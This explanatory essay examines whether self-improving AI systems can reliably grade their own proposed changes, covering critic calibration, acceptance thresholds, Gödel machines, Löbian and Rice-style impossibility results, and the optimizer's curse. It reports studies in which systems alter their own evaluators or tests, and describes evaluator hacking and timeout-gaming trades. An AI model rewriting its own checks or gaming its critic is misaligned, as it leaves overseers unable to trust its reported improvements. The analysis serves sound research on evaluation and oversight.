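# Can a model reliably grade its own proposed changes? Calibrated critics in self-improving AI systems

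## How a self-improving system decides which changes to keep

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to itself and keeps the ones that pass some check. Nearly all current systems run on a large language model, and often the model that writes a change also helps decide whether to keep it. Research on these systems is new. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a search that found 173 preprints on recursive self-improvement up to mid-October 2026, 106 of them posted since the first of September.

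An agent is a language model with tools and a standing set of instructions, called its prompt. Suppose an agent answers questions about spreadsheets and its prompt is stored in a text file. After a run of wrong answers, the model reads its logs and rewrites a paragraph of the file to include an instruction to check the units before adding up a column. A critic, which may be the same model with a different prompt, grades the edit by comparing the old and new files, or the answers each produced. If the grade is high enough, the new file replaces the old one and the next round starts from there. Otherwise, the system discards the edit and tries another.

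People already run loops like this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes months of running prompt-rewriting loops on contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality assessment, and counts eleven ways the evaluation signal failed. OpenAI's developer notebook *Self-Evolving Agents* automates the cycle for an agent that drafts regulatory documents for drug companies. In *UPA* (2026), a prompt-optimizing agent, the critic gets a question, a list of requirements and two responses, and picks one of five verdicts from "A much better" to "B much better". This critic is reference-free, meaning it isn't given the right answer.

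The proposer is the model or procedure that suggests an edit. The incumbent is the current version of the system, and the acceptance rule (many papers call it a gate) turns grades or test scores into a decision. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) define the incumbent after round *t* as the new candidate if the rule accepted it, and otherwise as the incumbent from round *t* − 1.

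### What can change, and how long a mistake lasts

The smallest change a model can make is to a single answer, which it drafts, criticizes and revises. If the criticism is wrong, the user gets a worse answer, but the error has no further effect.

Changing a prompt affects every later task, as does changing the model's weights or its harness (the code, tools and memory around the model). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as durable change to an agent's configuration, which includes its weights, prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to the temporary working state that the agent discards after a task don't count. Chen, Zhu and Zheng add two targets for change, the procedure that proposes changes and the evaluator that judges them. In 14 of the 90 studies they coded as self-described recursive self-improvement,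 the system altered its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference to anchor the evaluator.

Accepting a bad durable change also does damage in later rounds, partly because new candidates are compared with the incumbent. Suppose a system solves 60% of its tasks, accepts a bad edit, and drops to 55%. The next candidate scores 58%. The rule keeps it because it beats the incumbent by three points, but after two accepted changes the system scores lower than it did at the start. The proposer is also working from logs that the damaged version produced.

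The obvious acceptance rule, which keeps any candidate that scores higher on a fixed set of test tasks, often accepts changes that make the system worse. Gao and colleagues tested the rule with two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. On average, 45.59% of the updates it accepted were worse than the version they replaced. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit a persistent "skill document" and measured the share of previously solvable tasks that an accepted edit broke. Under the same rule, that share ranged from 2.5% on one benchmark to 42.8% on another. Both teams used real test scores, which are noisy, and picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overestimate how good the winner is. A critic that only gives opinions has the same problem, along with others.

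Wang and colleagues treat an accepted edit as irreversible, but Ren and colleagues point out that systems can undo updates, and that prompts and code are easier to restore than weights. Restoring a text file is trivial, but after many edits it is hard to tell which one did the harm. When several agents share a library of skills, the mistake can also spread between them, a risk that Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) single out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, their survey of 1,250 papers.

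### How much of a "self" does the grading

A system described as "self-improving" may grade its own work or rely on an outside grader. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) includes systems that use teacher models, verifiers and outside critics, provided the loop runs without continuous human involvement.

The critic is closest to the proposer when a model grades its own edit in the same conversation, with its reasons for making the edit still in the context. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) varied whom the conversation credited with an output and found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs credited to other models.

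Starting a fresh conversation removes that history, but the model keeps the same weights and so the same gaps in its knowledge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) roughly measures how much this matters by comparing the defects that different reviewers found. It calculates overlap by dividing the number of findings two reviews shared by the total number of distinct findings across both. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, and reviews by different models overlapped by 37% to 46%. This gap is smaller than strong claims about blind spots would suggest, and the paper presents it as a description of overlap, not a test of whether the reviewers make the same errors.

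Another model from the same developer is further removed from the model that proposed the change. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Together, the 17 models provided about as much information as three independent voters.

An unrelated critic is therefore better, though hardly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or base architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate, so choosing better critics may make their errors more alike. The pattern extends beyond language models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind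 of grader from another vendor. Shared training practices, ambiguous rubrics or disagreement among the human raters could explain this, and the paper reports that its data cannot separate these explanations.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng put the problem into a formula. Let *b* be the bias of the critic that steers the loop, for instance a fondness for long answers, and let λ be the degree to which a second, supposedly independent grader shares it. Then, if the second grader's remaining errors average out to zero, the gain it reports differs from the true gain by

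λ × (expected *b* of the final system − *b* of the initial system).

The second grader's check is accurate on average when λ = 0, but it reproduces the entire illusory gain when λ = 1. Using a grader from a different vendor does not make λ zero, and estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to *b*.

That reference is usually an external test, such as running the code, comparing the answer with a known one, or checking the proof. Chen, Wang and Qu rank proof checkers highest among evaluators, followed by tests and benchmarks, then trained or prompted judges, and finally a model's own confidence. They find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked evaluators, though they describe this pattern as qualitative. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial, would top any such ranking.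 Ordinary tests are weaker. In Wahi's loops, a syntactically broken prompt was once promoted because a parser silently fell back to a default that happened to raise the score.

Many self-improving systems still rely on a model's judgment, one of the weaker ways to decide which changes to keep. Of the 90 studies in the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 22% let the acting system's own judgment guide the improvement loop, and 38% used either that or a trained or prompted judge.

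### Good ranking and honest probabilities

Suppose the critic gives each proposed change a probability that it will help. There are two separate things to want from those numbers.

A critic is calibrated if its probabilities match how often changes help, so about 70% of the changes it rates at 70% turn out to help. Discrimination is how well it ranks helpful changes above unhelpful ones, regardless of the actual probabilities it gives them. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen helpful change ranks above a randomly chosen unhelpful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

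The Brier score combines the two. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, 1 if the change helped and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all changes, and lower is better. It is a strictly proper score, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probability. It also splits into parts, which *Calibration in Context* (2026) sets out as

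Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty,

where "discrimination" is now a quantity in the same units as the score, and uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency.

If 20% of proposed changes help, a critic that gives every change a 0.20 probability of helping is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.16. A second critic, adapted from an example in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), gives every helpful change a probability of 0.51 and every unhelpful one 0.49. It ranks the changes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its probabilities are so poorly calibrated that its Brier score is 0.24, worse than the first critic's.

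The flawless ranker can be fixed with a record of outcomes, by relabelling 0.51 as 1 and 0.49 as 0. This doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. Relabelling can't make the critic that always outputs 0.20 distinguish good changes from bad ones. This is a reason to consider discrimination first, but a system that has to act on the scores immediately needs them to be relabelled already.

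### A critic that is right 72% of the time

Here is a less extreme critic. Again 20% of all proposals help. The critic accepts 80% of the helpful ones and 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals:

| | Helps | Does not help | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic accepts | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Critic rejects | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The critic is right 720 times out of 1,000, or 72%. That sounds respectable until one looks at what it lets through. Of the 400 changes it accepts, only 160 help, which is 40%. (A rule that rejected everything would be right 80% of the time, so accuracy is a poor thing to advertise here.)

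False acceptance means keeping a change that does not improve true performance. Some papers report the share of unhelpful proposals that the critic accepts (30% in this table), while others report the share of accepted changes that are unhelpful (60%). Gao and colleagues track a version of the second rate, called the "false evolution rate", with a tolerance so that a change that loses a negligible amount need not count as an error.

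If a bad change hurts performance as much as a good one improves it, accepting every change this critic approves yields 160 gains and 240 losses, a net loss of 80 compared with making no changes. A calibrated version of the critic would give the approved changes a 0.40 probability of being good and the others about 0.07, so a sensible acceptance rule would reject all 1,000. An overconfident version that gives 0.9 and 0.1 ranks the changes in the same order and has the same AUROC, 0.75, but the same rule would accept the approved changes and incur the net loss.

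Proposals the critic accepts are twice as likely to help as random ones, but the harmful changes it accepts still outnumber the helpful ones. Spotting every good change would not fix this, because the critic would accept 200 helpful changes and 240 harmful ones. Gains would exceed losses if the critic accepted fewer than 20% of bad proposals instead of 30%. A better proposer would also work, even with the critic's error rates unchanged, if more than about 27% of its proposals helped.

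A critic's calibration depends on the proposals it grades as well as on the critic itself, and those proposals can change during a run. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) studies a coding agent that rewrites its own code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, only 49% of its self-edits left a working agent, so at most 49% could have improved it. When the original agent made all the edits instead, the share that left a working agent fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. A critic that was well calibrated for the early edits could easily be overconfident about the later ones.

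### Where to set the bar

The equal-cost case generalizes in two lines. Let a helpful change gain *G* and an unhelpful one lose *L*, and let *p* be the probability that the change helps. Accepting it is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and rejecting it is worth nothing, so the system should accept when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The bar is one half when a good change helps as much as a bad one hurts, and two thirds when a bad change hurts twice as much. The critic in the table, with its 0.40, is worth following only when a good change helps more than one and a half times as much as a bad one hurts. Wang and colleagues reach the same formula for single tasks. If breaking a solved task counts λ times as much as fixing a failed one (this λ is unrelated to the shared bias above), then fixes must make up more than λ/(1 + λ) of the tasks whose result changed.

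*L* should include the damage done in later rounds. This is a reason to set a high threshold for accepting changes to weights or shared skills, and a lower one for an edit that the system will soon test again and can easily drop. The table groups changes that have no effect with harmful ones, which makes the critic look somewhat worse than it is, because those changes do little harm beyond adding clutter.

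The flawless ranker fails here too, because it scores good changes at 0.51 and bad ones at 0.49. When the stakes are equal, those scores fall on the correct sides of the threshold only by luck. With a threshold of two thirds, it rejects every good change. If good changes gain twice what bad ones lose, the threshold falls to one third and it accepts every bad change. A threshold derived from gains and losses only works when the scores are calibrated probabilities. For this reason, a model with a higher AUROC can lose to a slightly weaker ranker with much better calibration, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows.

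### Reading a change, or running it

The system can estimate *p* in two ways. A critic can read the edit and judge whether it looks like an improvement, or the system can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and tally the results.

Having a model read a proposed change takes one call and works on anything, including legal advice and prose, where no test exists. Running the change takes computation and needs tasks with checkable results, but the sampling error shrinks as tasks are added, whereas repeated readings don't average out a model's bias. Some systems, such as the *UPA* critic, run both versions and then have a model read the outputs, so the result looks like a measurement but still depends on the model's judgment. Others, included in the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), check only that the new code compiles.

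Measurements can also mislead when the system picks the tasks. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent edited its own weights overnight and tried the edits on its own small tests. One night those tests showed it completing more tasks, but a further run on tasks the researchers had withheld from it did not confirm the gain. Without this check, which took 256 tasks a night, the edit would have been kept.

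A self-improving system can use both a model's judgment and test results. Gao and colleagues have a language model read each candidate change and its history, but use its judgment only to adjust how much evidence the change needs, within fixed limits. Test results then determine whether the system accepts the change. Under their assumption about how much reused test tasks inflate a candidate's scores, the upper limit on the expected share of harmful changes among those accepted holds even if the model's judgments are worthless. A bad judgment can still make the system reject a good change by requiring too much evidence.

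## What proofs show about programs that approve their own rewrites

The Gödel machine has the strictest acceptance rule, since it makes a change only after proving that the change raises expected utility. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) applied this rule to all of the machine's code, including the part that searches for rewrites.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, works through possible proofs in a formal system whose axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, the environment and the utility function. It looks for a proof of one kind of statement, the target theorem:

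utility of switching to the new program now > utility of carrying on with the current one.

When the searcher finds such a proof, the new program takes over. The right-hand side is the utility of carrying on, which means continuing to search, so it already includes whatever better rewrites the machine would find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls the resulting change globally optimal.

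A rule like this doesn't need calibration, because every change it accepts is sure to raise expected utility if the axioms are true. But the proofs are hard to get.

### Why the proofs are scarce

Some target theorems are easy to prove. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, but the starting program would first run a very long set-up phase. A short proof shows that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing. Another candidate is a theorem that justifies doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, since the time saved over the machine's lifetime far exceeds the time needed to make the edit.

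It is much harder to prove that telling a spreadsheet agent to check the units would help. The effect depends on which spreadsheets people will send and on how a neural network with billions of weights responds to an extra sentence, and nobody has axioms from which to derive it.

Even with better axioms and unlimited computing power, a machine that must prove a rewrite is an improvement before adopting it would pass over some real improvements. This follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine with limited computing power must also pass over improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

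In MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink said that work on building a working Gödel machine was still under way, ten years after the design appeared. Later systems use the name but don't require proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores, and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical certificate. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect forecast of how well each agent's best descendant will eventually perform could replace the proofs. This result assumes that test runs are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent's score matters. Even under these assumptions, the system still needs the forecast, and producing it is a harder version of the critic's job.

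### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Even with good axioms and plentiful computing power, a program may be unable to approve a successor much like itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, and found that the most straightforward way to formalize them is obstructed by Löb's theorem.

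*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action and a component, not fully trusted, that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion comes with a proof, in some formal theory *T*, that it does at least as well as the default. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, acts on the suggestion. Anyone who believes the theorems of *T* can conclude that this agent never does worse than its default.

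Now let the suggestion be to install a new version of the agent, built in the same way and using the same *T*. The old version cannot work out in advance everything the new one will do. It knows only that the new version will depart from its default when it has a proof in *T* that this is at least as good. To conclude that those departures will in fact be good, the old version needs to prove, for each relevant statement φ,

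if *T* proves φ, then φ is true.

People assume the conditional "if *T* proves φ, then φ" whenever they rely on mathematics, but Löb's theorem says that *T* can prove this conditional only for statements it already proves. A theory that proved it for every φ would therefore prove every statement, including that the new default is the worst possible policy. When φ is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent, which a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove about itself. So the agent cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite this way, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

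Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine has to prove that switching is strictly better than carrying on, but it cannot prove that its current theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine might accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore can't rule out that carrying on is unbeatable. If they are right, it may be unable to approve even the doubled subroutine. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes consistency, which an outside observer can also assume, but the machine can't prove it from within.

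Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes things worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some point. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. So it waits, each later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

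There are partial solutions. An agent can start with a strong theory and give each successor a slightly weaker one, but an agent that starts seven levels up can make only seven rewrites. A more promising construction uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which can prove the next one sound, but only for claims that something checkable holds at every time step (for instance, that the AI has not destroyed the world). *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) blocks Löb's theorem by modelling agents that don't always know whether they know something.

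Probably little of the obstacle itself carries over to a language model grading a prompt edit. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility preserve their own properties. A critic that gives a change a 0.7 chance of helping does not claim that all its judgments are true. The button argument could still apply, because it requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic scheme was vulnerable to almost the same argument.

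### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on automatic critics of every kind, including language models. They ask whether any program that always finishes and answers yes or no could accept exactly the changes that help. The program may use proofs, tests or a neural network.

The proofs treat agents as programs. The incumbent is *p*, the candidate is *q*, and *J* is true performance, which may be impossible to compute. A certifier *V* takes the pair (*p*, *q*) and returns 1 to accept the candidate or 0 to reject it.

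- *V* is sound if it accepts only real improvements: whenever *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*).
- *V* is complete if it accepts all of them: whenever *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1.

A sound certifier never wrongly accepts a change, and a complete one never misses a good change. By Theorem 1, no certifier can be both sound and complete for every pair of programs.

In the proof, a program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose a sound and complete *V* exists, and let the incumbent *p* be a program that just outputs 0, so *J*(*p*) = 0. The candidate *q* runs *V* on the pair (*p*, *q*), then outputs 0 if *V* accepts and 1 if *V* rejects.

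The program *q* has to refer to itself. Its construction starts with a recipe that turns any program *e* into a new program, "compute *V*(*p*, *e*) and output the opposite". The recipe is mechanical, since it only pastes *e* into a template. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from the theory of computation, any mechanical recipe like this has some program that behaves exactly like the program the recipe makes from it. For this recipe, that program is *q*. It computes the verdict on itself and outputs the opposite, and it always finishes because *V* always finishes.

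Now consider what *V* can answer.

If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and scores 0, the same as the incumbent. *V* has then accepted a change that is not an improvement, so *V* is not sound.

If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and scores 1, which beats the incumbent. *V* has then rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete.

Accepting and rejecting are the only possible answers, so no such *V* exists. The toy score is only for convenience. The argument works for any score that depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, as long as some behaviour scores higher than another. The candidate then imitates the worse behaviour if *V* accepts it and the better one if *V* rejects it.

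### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the critic

It is also impossible to guarantee finding one good change whenever the proposer offers one, which would be enough for a system that can't judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues show this even for a search program that can read the proposer's code. Their proposer lists a contrary candidate first and fills the rest of the list with copies of the incumbent. The first candidate is bad if the search program picks it, and good if the program picks anything else or reports that it found nothing, so the search fails in every case.

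Theorem 1 extends to critics that make random choices, as language models often do when they sample answers. Suppose a critic finishes on every sequence of coin flips, accepts each real improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts each other change with probability at most 1/3. An ordinary program could simulate all the sequences, add up the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when that is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete certifier, which Theorem 1 rules out.

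Hiding the critic from the proposer makes the contrary candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. A critic with memory also fails, because in each memory state it is a fixed certifier with its own contrary candidate. The theorems do not apply to human reviewers, because a process that consults a person is not the kind of program they cover.

### What a time limit restores

Guarantees become possible again when the system counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Let the timed score be 1 if the program outputs 1 within *T* steps, and let the system consider at most *B* proposals, with a limit on how long it waits for each. It can then run each candidate up to the limit and return the first one that scores higher than the current program. This search always finishes, returns only changes that raise the timed score, and finds one if any of the *B* proposals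 would raise it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of restriction, counting only behaviour within a finite simulated horizon.

The contrary candidate fails here because it has to run the whole search to do the opposite of the verdict. The search takes longer than *T* steps, so the candidate's timed score is 0.

This suggests a problem for critics that use little compute. If a critic finishes comfortably within *T* steps, a candidate has time to run it and do the opposite, so the critic can't be sound and complete even for the timed score. A model that reads an edit and gives an opinion in one call usually uses much less compute than the agent it grades, which may make hundreds of calls on a task. The guarantee applies only to systems that run the candidates.

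It also covers only the timed score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which that score rises every round while true performance falls. With ten tasks, for example, the first agent solves all ten but runs slightly over the time limit on each. Each update then brings one slow task under the limit and makes the agent fail another slow one.

| Round | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved eventually |
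| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

An acceptance rule that measures the timed score perfectly accepts all five updates, even though none is designed to game it. The starting point is contrived, since few people would deploy an agent that misses every deadline, but a real agent could plausibly make a similar trade. It might learn to give up early on hard contracts so that it finishes more of the easy ones before the benchmark's timeout.

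Rerunning the tests with a longer limit exposes the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend doing that from time to time. It is an open question how quickly the damage could build up if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### How much the impossibility matters

Moser and colleagues also wrote their three main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so any doubts should be about how the theorems apply.

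The most obvious objection is that nobody proposes programs like *q*. Such a program has to respond to the critic's verdict, and a system can prevent that by generating candidates with no feedback from the critic and no way to model it. Moser and colleagues accept that this works, but call it a strong restriction. Most loops tell the proposer which changes the critic accepted, and many also pass on the critic's comments. If the critic and proposer run on the same model, the proposer has a good model of the critic before the first round.

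Even so, *q* differs from ordinary reward hacking, which needs a change that scores well but works badly whether or not the critic accepts it. *q* is good only when rejected, so a proposer trying to get its changes accepted gains nothing from it. Moser and colleagues call *q* the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking. That seems fair as a description of how the proposer uses the critic as an oracle, but a stretch as a description of what happens in real loops.

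The impossibility doesn't depend on anyone trying to cheat, though. The paper that presents the certifier theorem describes it as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953, which holds that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. Once the incumbent is fixed, "does better than the incumbent" is such a property. The textbook proof, reproduced in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), constructs a program without reference to any critic. The program runs an arbitrary computation first and behaves well only if that computation finishes. A critic that judged all such programs correctly could tell which computations finish, and Turing proved that no program can do that.

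For example, suppose a candidate searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and outputs the right answer only after finding one. If the incumbent always fails, the candidate improves on it exactly when the conjecture is false. Nothing in the candidate refers to the critic. Beyond Rice's theorem, Moser and colleagues contribute an explicit candidate that defeats a given critic, the result about search, and an account of which limits restore the guarantees. Schmidhuber had already dismissed Rice's theorem as irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime, and the theorem about time limits supports much of that reply. The table above shows the effects of a badly chosen limit.

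Another objection is that the theorem sets too high a standard by requiring both soundness and completeness. Either guarantee alone is trivial, because rejecting every change is sound and accepting every change is complete. A system could instead accept only changes that come with a checkable proof, as the Gödel machine does. This is sound if the proof system is, but it misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that *q* beats *p* on the toy score includes proving that *p* never outputs 1, and if *p* runs forever, watching it for any finite time can't establish that. So even allowing for the objections here, a system that never accepts a bad change must miss some good ones.

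Most systems only need a critic that is right often enough. The theorem does not rule this out, because it only establishes that at least one bad case exists among all possible programs. In the version for randomized critics, the limit of 1/3 applies to each pair of programs separately, so a critic could be wrong about fewer than 1% of the proposals it actually receives without contradicting the theorem.

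Limits on typical proposals need assumptions about what those proposals look like. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, treats the critic as a classifier that sees some features of each change, where safe and unsafe changes overlap. Under that overlap, a critic that becomes stricter about unsafe changes also accepts fewer safe ones. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the best classifier that accepts a fraction δ of the unsafe changes accepts

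Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 1)

of the safe ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. Suppose the system faces a million proposals and δ is one in a million, so that the false acceptance rates add up to one over the whole run. Even if every proposal were safe, the critic would accept only about 87 of them. A verifier that proved safety for half of them would accept 500,000.

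Scrivens tested a verifier of this kind on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The verifier accepts a change to the weights only if the change is too small to move the model past a safety margin. It accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones. These results depend on estimates of how sharply the model's behaviour responds to changes in its weights. Such a verifier can show that a change is safe, but a separate test is needed to show that the change improves the model.

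Most of the gap comes from the limit of one false acceptance in a million proposals. If the critic may instead accept 1% of unhelpful changes, the same formula shows that it accepts about 9% of helpful ones. If 200 of 1,000 proposals are helpful, the system keeps about 18 good changes and 8 bad ones, which is a net gain when a bad change harms the system as much as a good one helps it. A critic can therefore be worth using even if it is far from sound and misses nine in ten good changes. These figures hold only while proposals come from the same two curves, and a proposer that learns from the critic's decisions can shift those curves.

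## Why the best-looking change is usually overrated

Suppose a system writes 20 candidate edits, tests each on a set of tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score reflects the edit's real effect plus luck, because an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The highest score usually includes good luck, so it overstates the edit's real effect. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

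*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that the problem is the overly optimistic estimate, and that the top scorer can still be the best bet among the 20. But a self-improving system also has to compare the winner with its current version, and an inflated estimate can make it accept a change it should have rejected.

Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If their true values are one unit apart, the best option wins 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for the second case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Clear differences between the options therefore reduce the overestimate, but by less than the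 original figures suggested. The overestimate is largest when options are close in quality, as twenty small edits to one prompt probably are.

### How far to shrink a score

Let θ be an edit's true effect, in percentage points of tasks solved compared with the incumbent. Suppose θ follows a bell curve across a proposer's edits, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The measured score *x* is θ plus noise, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

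Once *x* is known, the probability of each possible θ is proportional to the product of the two curves:

exp[ −(θ − μ)² / 2τ² − (*x* − θ)² / 2σ² ].

As a function of θ this is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak, (θ − μ)/τ² = (*x* − θ)/σ², and solving for θ gives

expected effect = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (*x* − μ).

The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between edits. The formula pulls every score towards μ, which is why statisticians call it shrinkage. It also holds for the winner if the edits' effects and errors are independent, because the 19 lower scores then add no information about the winner's effect beyond what its own score provides.

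Now suppose the average edit lowers the score by one point (μ = −1), with τ = 1 and σ = 2. A σ of two points is about the noise in a test of 600 pass-or-fail tasks when the agent solves 60% of them and the incumbent's own score is known accurately. Only 16% of these edits really help.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24, and the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about −1 + 1.87 × 2.24 ≈ +3.2. The shrinkage fraction is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the winner's expected true effect is

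−1 + 0.2 × (3.2 + 1) ≈ −0.2.

A system that adopts the winner expects to gain 3.2 points and on average loses 0.2.

A critic that takes the +3.2 at face value, with an error of two points either way, would give the edit a 94% chance of helping. A calibrated critic would give it 43%. It would also accept only edits that score above +4, where the expected effect becomes positive (in general, above −μσ²/τ²). The best of 20 edits scores that high in fewer than a quarter of rounds, and in the other rounds the system should keep the incumbent.

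Choosing from more candidates improves the winner's expected effect, but it also makes the winner's score more misleading. With 200 candidates, the winner scores about +5.1, while its expected effect is now slightly positive at +0.2. The overestimate has grown from 3.3 points to 4.9.

### What a calibrated critic has to know

The correction depends on μ, τ and σ, and wrong values can reverse the decision. A critic that assumes the average edit is neutral (μ = 0) would shrink +3.2 to +0.6 and accept the edit. A critic that uses the right mean but twice the true spread (τ = 2) would shrink it to +1.1 and also accept. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that shrinkage in online experiments is also sensitive to the assumed distribution of effects.

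A system can estimate all three from its own test records. Rerunning one unchanged version shows how much scores vary by luck, which gives σ. The average score of all proposals gives μ. This average must include the rejected proposals, because the accepted ones were selected partly for lucky scores and would inflate it. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the proposals' scores gives τ², which in the example is 5 − 4 = 1. The estimates go out of date when the proposer changes or starts making a different kind of edit.

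When all candidates have been tested equally, shrinkage changes their estimates but not their ranking. When some have been tested more than others, it can also change which one ranks first. In the example, an edit that scores +3 with noise of two points has an expected effect of −0.2, while an edit that scores +1.5 on 16 times as many tasks has noise of half a point and an expected effect of +1.0.

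Measuring τ or the critic's accuracy across unrelated tasks can also mislead. A critic that gives high marks on easy questions and low marks on hard ones can agree well with the truth overall, even if it gives every answer to the same question the same mark. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the best of four responses has a quality of 0.90, but a judge that ties all four delivers about 0.74, the same as picking at random. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking a verified piece of work from among four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because each extra flawed alternative might get a lucky score.

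The system can avoid most of these assumptions by testing the winner again on tasks that played no part in choosing it. Scores on the old tasks would still include the luck that helped it win. The new score is right on average, but still noisy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates choosing the best option from estimating how good the chosen one is, and shows that the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants. An acceptance rule needs the estimate, because it compares the winner with making no change.

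### Errors that survive more testing

More tasks reduce the noise, and the curse with it. Each row of this table uses four times as many tasks as the one above, with the same 20 candidates:

| Tasks per candidate | Noise (points) | Winner's average score | Winner's expected true effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 2 | +3.2 | −0.2 |
| 2,400 | 1 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| 9,600 | 0.5 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

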